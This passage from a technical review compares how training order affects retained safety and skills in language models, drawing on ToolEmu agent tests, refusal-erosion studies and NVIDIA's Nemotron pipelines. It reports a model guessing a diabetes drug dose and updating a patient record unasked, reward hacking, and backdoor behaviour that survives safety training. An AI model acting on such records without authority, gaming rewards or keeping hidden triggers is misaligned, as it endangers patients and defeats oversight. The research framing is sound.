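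Unless all groups lose equally, some group always loses more than the average, so finding one that does is weak evidence of bias. The consistency of the rankings across tasks is stronger evidence. Examples about Muslims had the largest loss after each of the three capability tasks, and those about Jewish and Native American people were repeatedly among the five largest of 13. The rankings after training on ToxiGenQA then ARC and on ToxiGenQA then CQA had a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical order. On BBQ, questions about age and disability stayed among the four worst-affected of nine categories. The results don't show why these groups are more vulnerable.

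### Curvature on safety tasks

Ung and colleagues also tested whether later updates cause more forgetting when the first task's loss rises steeply around its minimum. They estimated the largest curvature of the loss after each task from 50 training examples. Training on BBQ and ToxiGenQA ended in much sharper minima than training on the capability tasks. SaFeRDialogues, the safety task the model forgot least, had lower curvature. Curvature after the first task explained 85 percent of the variation in average forgetting.

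That relationship is strong, but it is based on only six tasks. Curvature after the first task also can't explain differences caused by the second. ToxiGenQA had the same curvature whether CQA or CQA2 followed, yet it lost 4 points in one case and 38 in the other. That difference must come from the size or direction of the second update.

As expected, higher learning rates in the second stage caused more forgetting. Higher rates in the first stage reduced forgetting for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased it for ToxiGenQA. Ung and colleagues suspect that training on ToxiGenQA had not converged at the lowest rate, where accuracy was only 73 percent.

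### Safety and helpfulness in tool use

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected a similar pattern in models that act through software tools. Plaut tested this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the finished attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but omit important information. In one task, the user asks for a patient's dose of a diabetes drug to be increased but doesn't give the new dose. One model guessed 1,500 milligrams and updated the record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

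The four models tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters and had already received safety training from their developers. They still scored poorly on safety, as did the 15 other open-weight models in the study, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore had to add safety training before testing whether helpfulness training would erode it.

The training data came from 27 models that each attempted all 144 tasks. Plaut paired attempts at the same task if their scores differed by at least 2 points and used the pairs for DPO, with the safer attempt preferred in one dataset and the more helpful one in another. Two evaluator models produced separate datasets, and each trained model was scored by the evaluator whose data was not used to train it. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing, and every sequence was run with three seeds. All training used low-rank adaptation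 (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Plaut measures how much of the safety gain survives as

$$\text{Persist}(S)=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $(S,H)$ is a model trained on safety and then helpfulness, while $(S)$ and $(H)$ are models trained on only one. Safety persistence is 1 if helpfulness training did not change safety, and 0 if the model ended up only as safe as one trained on helpfulness alone. For Phi 4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, the safety scores are 2.39 for $(S,H)$, 1.55 for $(H)$ and 2.66 for $(S)$, so safety persistence is 0.84 / 1.11 = 0.76. Helpfulness persistence uses the same formula with safety and helpfulness swapped.

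| Model | Persistence of safety | Persistence of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Phi 4, 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| Average (95% interval) | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.90) | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.20) |

These figures are for the setting that lets the model move further from its starting point. Under the tighter setting, the averages were 0.84 and 0.04. A repeat of the experiment with four times the LoRA rank, which gives the added weights more capacity, produced safety averages of 0.80 and 0.92.

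Order makes much less difference to the final scores than to the persistence figures. The next table averages Plaut's published scores over the four models and both evaluators, for the same setting as above.

| Training | Safety (of 3) | Helpfulness (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
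| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Both orders produce models close to the one trained only on safety. The two differ by 0.11 in safety and 0.04 in helpfulness, and under the tighter setting the order with safety last is slightly safer. In this experiment, safety training outweighed helpfulness training whether it came first or last, and the order had little effect.

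Plaut raises the possibility that safety persisted only because the helpfulness training was ineffective. Plaut is skeptical of this explanation but has not ruled it out, and the table also gives it some support. On its own, helpfulness training left average helpfulness unchanged, and it lowered Llama's from 2.26 to 1.95. After safety training, it recovered only 0.14 of the 0.73 points between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models. The models had room to improve, since the best attempts in the training data came from models that averaged between 2.6 and 2.8. A second stage that changes nothing would give a persistence of exactly 1, so the measure can't distinguish durable safety from weak later training.

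DPO holds a model close to a reference copy, which in the second stage was the safety-trained model. Plaut rules out this constraint as the reason the second stage changed the scores much less than the first, because the first stage had the same constraint relative to the source model.

### Why the two experiments disagree

One difference between the studies is how they define safety. In Ung and colleagues' experiments it mostly means choosing the right label or option, so a model loses points as soon as it changes its answer format or starts guessing. In Plaut's it means checking before acting, which can take many forms. SaFeRDialogues is closest to Plaut's test because it also scores free-form replies, and scores on it fell little. Neither study measures refusals of harmful requests, which is what safety usually means in research on chat models.

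Ung and colleagues also used SFT, while Plaut used DPO. But DPO does not seem to be gentler on earlier safety training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with six methods on the same harmless data and measured how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, succeeded. The methods differed little after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but after 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, SFT and DPO had made models the most vulnerable. Averaged over all amounts of training on school mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time after SFT and 9.1 percent after DPO, with margins of error of more than a percentage point. DPO had this effect even though its data included unsafe answers as the rejected option. The comparison covers only the later training stage, so safety learned through DPO might still last longer than safety learned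 through SFT.

Overlap between the tasks could work in either direction. Plaut suggests that safety training may leave a model that is also "locally (near-)optimal" for helpfulness, so that further training cannot easily improve it. Any such optimum would be only local, because the safety-trained models were much less helpful than the helpfulness-trained ones.

Theory suggests that this kind of overlap should cause conflict. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyze training on both kinds of data at once, with a weight $\lambda$ on the safety loss. They prove that the model's shortfall on the capability task, compared with the best possible model, is at most

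$$\lambda\sum_{x}\hat{D}(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only the prompts $x$ that appear in both datasets, and $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often the prompt appears in the safety data. The KL term measures how far the answers in the safety data, $\hat{\mu}(x)$, differ from those in the capability data, $\mu_f(x)$. Without shared prompts the bound is zero, so the two goals need not conflict. Plaut's two datasets come from the same tasks but often mark different answers as preferred, and every way of combining them traded one score for the other. The changes in the two scores fell close to a straight line ($R^2 = 0.77$). The theorem is therefore consistent with the trade-off, but it gives no reason to expect safety to survive a second training stage that works against it.

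The disagreement seems most likely to come from the strength of the second stage. Ung and colleagues' capability stages taught the model nearly as much as it learned from the same task alone, while Plaut's helpfulness stage barely changed helpfulness, so it would have erased little of the earlier safety training. The clearest test would be to repeat Plaut's sequence with helpfulness training that measurably improves helpfulness. Until someone does that, the 84 percent figure is reasonable evidence about one benchmark and one training recipe, but weak evidence that safety is durable in general.

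### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Much more research tests only one order. Researchers start with a model that already refuses harmful requests, fine-tune it on something else and count the unsafe answers. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that about 100 harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety training, and that ordinary, harmless instruction datasets also weakened it, though less. According to later work by the same group, cited in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training is fragile because it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which later fine-tuning can easily change.

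In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning on harmless data need not make a model less safe. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on Dolly, a set of about 14,000 ordinary instructions. With typical settings, the model then gave unsafe answers to 16.0 percent of harmful requests. Adjusting the batch size, the learning rate and how many steps of gradients accumulate before each update reduced this to 4.6 percent, with similar scores on general conversation. The researchers gave slower settings more passes over the data so that the model still learned the task. Keeping a running average of the weights during training reduced unsafe answers further, to about 3 percent.

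Kim and colleagues explain this with the idea of a "safety basin", a region of weights around the original model where its refusals survive. Large, noisy updates push the model out of it. Chen and colleagues prove a related bound. Suppose the fine-tuned weights stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the safety-trained weights $\theta_s$. Then

$$G_s(\theta)\le G_s(\theta_s)+L_s\,\varepsilon$$

where $G_s$ is the shortfall on the safety data and $L_s$ is the fastest rate at which the safety loss can change in that region. Their experiments show the cost of relying on this constraint, since keeping the weights close also limited what the model learned. Those experiments used general instructions in place of safety data, so they test the mathematics more than the safety of a real model.

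The 4.6 percent figure is limited by its reliance on keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a standard refusal phrase. This method would count an answer that apologizes and then complies as safe, and would miss a refusal in unusual words.

The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the settings. In the same study, 18.5 percent of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on Alpaca, another instruction dataset, compared with 0.0 and 0.2 percent after fine-tuning on two samples of ORCA. ORCA was the most similar of the three datasets to a public safety dataset, but the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Kim and colleagues doubt that it explains the difference.

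### Safety data that resembles later data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about similarity by changing the safety data and keeping the later task fixed. They trained the base Llama 2 model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety data, using either a full set of 7,774 harmful requests with safe replies or a subset of it. One subset contained the safety examples most similar to the later task's data, and another contained the least similar, as measured by the model's internal representations.

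They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, SAMSum (conversations to summarize), 100 examples of list-writing, or 100 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the 7-billion-weight model answered unsafely.

| Moment of testing | No safety data | 1,000, similar | 1,000, dissimilar | 5,000, similar | 5,000, dissimilar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later fine-tuning | 63.3 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
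| After Alpaca | 55.3 | 48.3 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| After SAMSum | 55.7 | 55.0 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| After 100 list examples | 79.0 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| After 100 harmful examples | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 |

Models trained on dissimilar safety data were slightly safer after almost every later task. The dissimilar subset did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, including runs that mixed defensive data into the later stage. The headline gap of 10.3 points is one of the larger differences, and comes from the 13-billion-weight model after SAMSum (80.3 against 70.0 percent). Most gaps are between 2 and 5 points, which is within the noise for any one comparison if the test has about 300 prompts, as the scores suggest, so the consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

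The amount of safety data mattered more, though no amount prevented unsafe answers from increasing. Training on Alpaca raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3 to 32 percent in a model that had trained on all the safety data, while models that had trained on 1,000 chosen examples reached 45 to 48 percent. In the models with 1,000 safety examples, five steps of training on the harmful examples raised the rate from about 21 percent to at least 70 percent.

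Hsiung and colleagues propose that data similar to the safety training data activates the same internal representations, so later updates change the weights that encode safety. Ung and colleagues found large losses between tasks with matching formats, which fits this explanation. Kim and colleagues' ORCA result does not fit it, but they measured similarity differently and compared only three datasets.

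These experiments show that later training can erode safety and which settings make the erosion worse. None of them puts safety training last, so they can't show whether it would work better there or what the drawbacks would be. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* tests all six orders of three tasks, always after safety training. It shows whether the order of those tasks affects safety, but not whether safety training should follow them.

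### Safety through the stages of a released model

Refusal rates can also change during a developer's own post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on two safety benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
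| Instruct line, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct line, after the final RL stage | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think line, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think line, after the final RL stage | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT brought most of the improvement, and DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both lines. On AILuminate, the Instruct line's final unsafe rate was twice its rate after SFT. Models trained with RL directly from the base model were sometimes less safe than the base model. One trained on general tasks was less safe on both benchmarks, and one trained on mathematics scored 39.2 percent on AILuminate.

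Checkpoints from a single training order can't show that safety data should come after DPO. Even comparing model lines trained on the same recipe would require repeated runs, because Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds failed on noticeably different prompts after identical safety training.

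### The cost of safety training after reasoning training

Putting safety training last would keep later capability training from eroding it, but safety training can itself reduce capability. In 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that it made reasoning models safer but lowered their reasoning ability, an effect they named the "safety tax". *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes both problems: reasoning training weakens a model's earlier safety training, and restoring safety then weakens its reasoning.

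The method of safety training seems to strongly affect how much accuracy a model loses. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that updating all the weights made a reasoning model much safer but less accurate, while LoRA made it about as safe and kept its accuracy close to the original. This held for three model sizes, two architectures and four reasoning tests in mathematics, science and code. Even rank 1, the smallest possible LoRA rank, gave an excellent trade-off between safety and accuracy.

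*ThinkSafe* instead changes the source of the training text. It steers the model towards refusing harmful requests and trains it on its own safety reasoning. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, became safer this way than with GRPO, reasoned about equally well, and took much less time to train. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' argument that training changes a model less when the examples resemble what it already writes.

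These studies all trained reasoning first, so they don't show what reasoning accuracy would have been if the same safety data had come first. The small loss of reasoning accuracy under LoRA may not carry over to other abilities. Plaut used LoRA throughout and still saw helpfulness fall from 2.21 to 1.58 when safety training followed helpfulness training. Refusing dangerous requests rarely conflicts with solving equations, but a model often has to choose between completing a vague instruction and stopping to ask about it.

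### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

Safety training may also fail to remove earlier bad behaviour when it comes last. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally on most prompts and badly when a particular cue appeared, for example by writing code with security holes. The bad behaviour largely survived standard safety training, including SFT, RL and training on adversarial prompts. The adversarial training could teach the model to recognize its cue more precisely. In follow-up work, safety training did remove some planted behaviours, so persistence depends on how the experimenters plant them.

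The behavior likely persisted because the safety data did not contain the cue. The model already behaved well on prompts without it, so training had little to correct. GRPO failed similarly in the survey-opinion experiments because it could not change a preference when the model never sampled the alternative.

This evidence also covers only one training order, and researchers deliberately introduced the behaviour they studied. It shows that safety training can leave earlier behaviour in place, but not how often ordinary training produces hidden behaviour of this kind.

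### Safety data during pretraining

Safety training could instead start before the model has learned most of its capabilities. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that began receiving safety interventions, including unsafe text labeled as unsafe, at different points in pretraining. Under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started the interventions after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and the least safe were those that trained only on safe data, without the interventions. Models that started in the middle were also easier to steer towards refusals when attackers added optimized strings of text to their requests.

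Starting safety interventions from the beginning was best only when the model generated text with SafeBeam, a search procedure that steers it towards safer continuations. The paper suggests that a model may benefit from training on general, safe text before any safety intervention, and that the resulting safety may hold up better against later harmless fine-tuning.

These results are evidence against the idea that starting earlier is always better. They are hard to compare with the post-training experiments, because starting the interventions at 60 percent of pretraining instead of 20 percent also leaves less room for safety data. The best starting point also depended on how the model generated its text, so a developer who tested only one generation method could pick the wrong starting point.

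## What developers report about their own training pipelines

Developers of large models rarely run a full pipeline in two orders, because each run is expensive. They publish the order they chose, their reasons and sometimes the scores after each stage. Olmo 3 follows the usual order of SFT, DPO and RL, as the Allen Institute's earlier Tülu 3 did. Between December 2025 and March 2026, teams at NVIDIA described three pipelines that differ from this order and from one another.

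The pipelines differ most in where they place preference RL, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This stage uses a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts it directly after SFT, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts it fourth of seven stages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains general abilities first and ends with preference RL.

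| Model | Stages after SFT, in order |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | DPO, RL |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Preference RL, instruction following, mathematics, code, software engineering |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Instruction following, a mixture of three subjects, on-policy distillation, preference RL, long documents, code, software engineering |
| Nemotron 3 Super | A mixture of 21 RL environments, software engineering, preference RL |

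### Preference training first

Wang and colleagues post-trained two Qwen3 base models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT they ran five RL stages, all with GRPO. They used different prompts for SFT and RL, so the models could not earn rewards by recalling memorized answers. The table shows scores for an 8-billion-parameter version that always reasons before it answers. Bold marks each skill's score right after the stage that trained it.

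| Test | SFT | Preference RL | Instructions | Mathematics | Code | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat (ArenaHard) | 71.7 | **89.9** | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.3 | 45.5 | **83.3** | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | **80.2** | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | **71.0** | 71.4 |
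| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | **38.5** |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |

For most skills, the model kept what it had learned in the stage that trained them. Compared with its best earlier scores, the final model scored 1.0 point lower on instruction following, 0.4 lower on mathematics and 0.4 higher on programming. Its chat score fell 4.1 points, more than a fifth of what it had gained from preference RL. Some of these changes are due to chance. No stage trained graduate-level science directly, yet that score fell 3.5 points over two stages and then rose 3.9 during the code stage. Wang and colleagues attribute most changes of a few points on unrelated tests to noise in testing and to which checkpoint they picked.

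The largest drop, far outside that noise, came during preference RL, when the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. The model lost some of an ability that SFT had given it. The 14-billion-weight model lost 13.6 points at the same stage. Wang and colleagues blame similar prompts and conflicting goals. The reward model gives higher scores to answers that people like, while IFEval checks mechanically whether an answer obeys rules such as a word limit. Their claim that later stages "rarely degrade" earlier abilities covers only the stages after preference RL, in which the reward comes from a program or another check against a known solution.

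Preference RL also produced the largest gain in programming, 10.6 of the 14.7 points gained after SFT, although Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from that stage. They attribute the gain to preference RL shortening the SFT model's wordy, repetitive answers, which let the model finish more solutions within its 64,000-token reasoning limit. This transfer is their main reason for putting preference RL first.

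### Protecting chat from the instruction stage

Instruction following also damaged chat quality, and Wang and colleagues changed the reward to limit the harm. At first they rewarded only obedience, so a badly written summary earned full marks if it stayed under 300 words. For models that always reason, they then combined two signals:

$$r=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(z) & \text{if the answer obeys the instructions}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

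Here $z$ is the reward model's score for the answer, measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt. An obedient answer gets a reward of 1.73 if it scores one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it scores one below. A disobedient answer gets zero, however well written it is.

Even with this reward, the chat score fell 3.6 points in the instruction stage. Wang and colleagues protected a different version, which can answer with or without reasoning, by training instruction following only in the mode without reasoning. Its chat score, tested with reasoning, fell 2.1 points. A plain instruction stage would lower chat scores more than these figures show, because the table reflects the combined effect of the stage order and the protections.

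### Orders the developers tried and dropped

Wang and colleagues mention several other orders without publishing scores for them. On the model with two modes, training instruction following before preference RL gave "much worse results". In the stage table, preference RL lowered the model's score on precise instructions by about 21 points, while instruction training lowered its chat score by between 2 and 4 points. The reversed order may have done worse because no instruction training came after preference RL to recover the larger loss.

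In an early study, the developers ran mathematics and code first, then preference RL and instruction following. They changed the order because a model that had been through preference RL started mathematics with a higher score and needed far fewer steps. They report a benefit from transfer and lower compute use, but do not say that preference RL had erased what the model learned in mathematics.

Two other observations suggest that the results of the mathematics stage depended little on the stages before it. Skipping instruction following and going straight from preference RL to mathematics gave very similar results. Wang and colleagues also applied their mathematics recipe to five different 8-billion-weight checkpoints during development, and each time accuracy on AIME 2024 reached about 90 percent within 500 steps. This is mild evidence that a long enough RL stage can hide differences in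 earlier training, at least on the skill it trains, although 90 percent may be close to the ceiling for a model of this size.

### Why reinforcement learning in sequence should forget little

Wang and colleagues give several reasons to expect little forgetting from a series of RL stages. The model writes its own training data, so old behaviours keep appearing in its samples and persist if they still earn reward. In SFT, the old examples disappear unless the developer replays them. This argument applies only when the new prompts call for the old behaviour. During a mathematics stage the model answers only mathematics questions, so a habit it shows only in conversation is neither sampled nor rewarded. Such a habit can erode badly, as when Llama lost 29 chat points during a mathematics stage in experiments by Cai and colleagues.

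They also point out that RL rewards an outcome and does not dictate each token, so the model can often improve without rewriting text that already works. The token-level measurements in ACLArena support this, since almost all the change there happened during SFT.

Wang and colleagues also argue that rewards for mathematics, code and helpful conversation mostly agree, because all favour accurate answers. They expect forgetting when rewards disagree sharply and the prompts look alike, and their model's drop in instruction following is a clear example. They therefore kept the subjects' prompts as distinct as they could. In an early run, leaving mathematics prompts in the preference stage lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 2 percent, because the reward model judges mathematics less reliably than a checker does.

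They also order the stages from general to specialised, so that later general training does not overwrite specialised skills. Their stage table does not show whether this rule helps, because it covers only one order. The controlled swaps of chat and mathematics did not consistently support the rule. NVIDIA departed from it with its larger model, putting the most general stage last.

### Instruction following first

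Yang and colleagues started from a different base model, with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. They wrote that the best order depends on how the particular model behaves and learns, and is "not a universal constant". Better SFT data and a wider range of RL tasks had changed their model's behaviour enough that the earlier order no longer suited it. Their rule of thumb is to find the order that causes the least interference between subjects while favouring the subjects that matter most.

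The developers trained instruction following first because it harms chat quality, while their preference RL had a negligible effect on instruction scores. A later preference stage can therefore repair chat quality without hurting instruction following. This order also let them drop the reward model from the instruction stage, which saves compute. The early instruction stage gave them a strong teacher for later distillation.

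The two pipelines report opposite effects of preference RL on instruction following, a loss of 14 to 21 points in the first and almost none in the second. Several differences could explain this:

- **Reward model.** Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-weight model that outputs a single score. Yang and colleagues used one with 235 billion weights that reasons about two answers and then compares them. Wang and colleagues had predicted that a reward model of this kind would reduce the conflict.
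- **Length.** The first pipeline's preference stage took about 800 steps of 1,024 answers each, and the second's took about 30 steps of 2,048. The second therefore trained on about 61,000 answers, against 819,000 in the first.
- **Constraint.** The second pipeline added a small KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point, while the first used none.

A stage with one-thirteenth as many answers and a restraint on how far the model changes would probably do less damage in either position. Yang and colleagues found that their preference stage could still harm instruction following, and that the drop was too large to recover fully when they ran the stage both with and without reasoning, as Wang and colleagues had done. The change of order is therefore partly a response to a changed recipe, and neither team published scores for both orders under one recipe.

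The finished model scored 82.9 on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, compared with the 83.13 that Yang and colleagues report for their instruction stage. If they measured that score right after the instruction stage, the model's score barely fell over the six later stages.

### Distillation in the middle of the sequence

Yang and colleagues repeat the claim that RL stages resist forgetting, but they also describe "capability drift" that grows with the number of environments. Some RL stages made the model's answers less varied and its reasoning shorter, which hurt its performance in mathematics. Preference RL could weaken instruction following. Yang and colleagues say a well-designed order causes much less forgetting than an arbitrary one, but they give no scores for an arbitrary order.

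Their answer was to put on-policy distillation third, after instruction following and the mixed stage. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes, training uses the difference

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.3, the difference in log probability is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the difference is −1.39, and training makes it less likely.

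The prompt determines which of three teachers supplies the probabilities. All three come from earlier in the same project:

- For mathematics, the teacher is the model as it stood after SFT.
- For chat, it is a copy of the SFT model that went through preference RL separately.
- For instructions, tool use and science questions, it is a checkpoint from the two RL stages just completed.

The choice of mathematics teacher suggests that the RL stages had lowered the model's mathematical ability and that distillation was partly meant to restore it. In a test on mathematics alone, the model's AIME 2025 score rose from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps of distillation, matching the teacher's score. GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

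For chat, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. Preference RL took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. This comparison overstates distillation's advantage because the 52 steps don't include training the chat teacher.

Preference RL comes fourth in the main sequence, but the student had already learned from a preference-trained model, the chat teacher, in the third stage. A list of stages does not show this because the pipeline branches and rejoins.

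### All subjects at once

NVIDIA (2025) reached a different conclusion for its Nemotron 3 family, announced in the same month as the first cascade. It trained the models on mathematics, code, software engineering, chat, tool use and other subjects at the same time. It found this more stable than training in separate stages, better overall and less prone to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores without doing what the developer wanted, for example by writing a bad summary that gets full marks for its length.

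NVIDIA gave no figures for the comparison. It compared mixing with the staged approach of its earlier Nemotron Nano 2, not with a cascade, so the finding does not show that mixing would beat either of the cascades. Mixing could plausibly reduce reward hacking, since a trick that raises reward in one environment would lower it in others, but NVIDIA did not test this.

NVIDIA kept the mixture for Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-weight model, and expanded it to 21 environments. It reported that training in a single environment caused severe regressions on other tests, while the mixture gave steady gains. Its explanation is that every update on the mixture reflects all the subjects, so no skill goes untrained for long.

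Software engineering still got its own stage afterwards. A model solving a software problem explores a repository, edits files and runs tests over many turns, so each attempt takes much longer to generate than an answer to a mathematics question and would slow the whole mixture. Preference RL followed, to improve instruction following, robustness and general conversation quality.

Both later stages built on training from the mixed stage, which already included single-step software repairs as preparation and used NVIDIA's preference reward model throughout. They therefore resemble extra practice more than the separate subjects of a cascade. The software stage also seems at odds with the finding about single environments, because it trains on one kind of task. NVIDIA separated it for speed and does not claim that the separation prevents forgetting.

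The cascade teams and the Nemotron 3 teams disagree about whether to train on long documents separately. Yang and colleagues found that adding other subjects to their long-document stage lowered scores on unrelated tests, so they trained on long documents alone for about 30 steps. Nemotron 3 Super trained on them in a mixture of 21 environments. Both teams used GRPO, so the difference must come from the models, the data, the length of training or the details of the mixture. The published results aren't enough to tell which.

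Yang and colleagues did mix some subjects. Their second stage combined science questions, tool use and structured output, because they saw no interference among them and all three took a similar amount of time to generate and check. Developers can therefore choose how many subjects to put in each stage as well as how to order the stages.

### Orders set by cost

Some of these choices follow from the computing system. The cascade teams update the model only with answers it has just written, so in a batch that mixes subjects, the slowest subject to check delays the rest. Wang and colleagues note that a program can check a mathematics answer orders of magnitude faster than it can test code. Checking 1,024 programming answers took them 1,172 seconds at first and 416 after they ran the checks in parallel with other work.

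Nemotron 3 Super was trained with an asynchronous system, in which some machines generate answers continuously while others update the model. The copy of the model generating answers may be at most one update behind. This removes much of the waiting and makes it practical to mix fast and slow subjects, so the engineering argument for a cascade is weaker for a team with such a system.

Separate stages also let a developer choose settings for each subject. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 12,000 tokens in preference RL, but raised the limit to 40,000 over the mathematics stage. They sampled more varied answers in mathematics and code than in earlier stages. They gave reasoning that switched languages a reward of −1 in mathematics, but 0 in code because the penalty hurt performance there. Training on a mixture of subjects can in principle apply different rewards to different prompts, but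 all the subjects share one learning rate and one schedule.

A pipeline's order can make sense for reasons unrelated to what the model retains. All three NVIDIA pipelines place the software stage late, but the stated reasons differ. The cascade teams call software a specialised skill that belongs after general ones, while the Nemotron 3 team separated the stage because it is slow. The shared placement is therefore weaker evidence for a general rule than it looks.

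### Stages inside supervised fine-tuning

The teams also differ on whether to split SFT. Wang and colleagues split it by length, training first on examples of up to 16,000 tokens and then on examples of up to 32,000. They reused the general conversation data in the second stage, a form of replay. Yang and colleagues used a single stage with examples packed into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

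NVIDIA found that a single stage made Nemotron 3 Super noticeably worse at tasks with a long input and a short answer. It therefore trained with two different averages of the same loss, one after the other. With $\ell_t$ as the loss on token $t$, $O_c$ as the answer tokens of conversation $c$ and $B$ as the batch of conversations, they are

$$L_{\text{first}}=\frac{\sum_{c\in B}\sum_{t\in O_c}\ell_t}{\sum_{c\in B}|O_c|},\qquad L_{\text{second}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c\in B}\frac{1}{|O_c|}\sum_{t\in O_c}\ell_t$$

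The first average counts every token equally, and the second counts every conversation equally. Suppose a batch holds one answer of 10,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.2 and one of 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0. The first average is 0.218, because the short answer contributes only 1 percent of the tokens. The second is 1.1, because each answer has half the weight. According to NVIDIA, the first stage taught long reasoning, and the second restored short answers without losing the long reasoning.

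The second stage changed the data as well as the average. It kept 85 percent of the original mixture and added long documents of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, which may account for some of the recovery.

### Two routes from one base model

Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model of the Nemotron 3 family, started post-training from the same base model. Nano went through mixed RL, then preference RL, then mixed RL again. Nemotron-Cascade 2 beat Nano on nearly all tests, which Yang and colleagues regard as further evidence for a cascade with distillation.

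| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| Chat (ArenaHard v2) | 67.7 | 83.5 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.1 | 92.4 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 50.2 |
| Tool calling (BFCL v4) | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Translation from English (WMT24++) | 86.2 | 84.1 |

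The shared base model makes this a better comparison than most between released models, but the two differ in much more than training order. Yang and colleagues built a new SFT dataset, with millions of worked solutions from stronger teacher models, and added the distillation stage. In mathematics, the SFT model served as the teacher, and distillation brought the student up to its level at 92.0, close to the finished model's 92.4. Most of the mathematics lead over Nano therefore apparently existed before any RL stage began.

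### Tests the developers did not run

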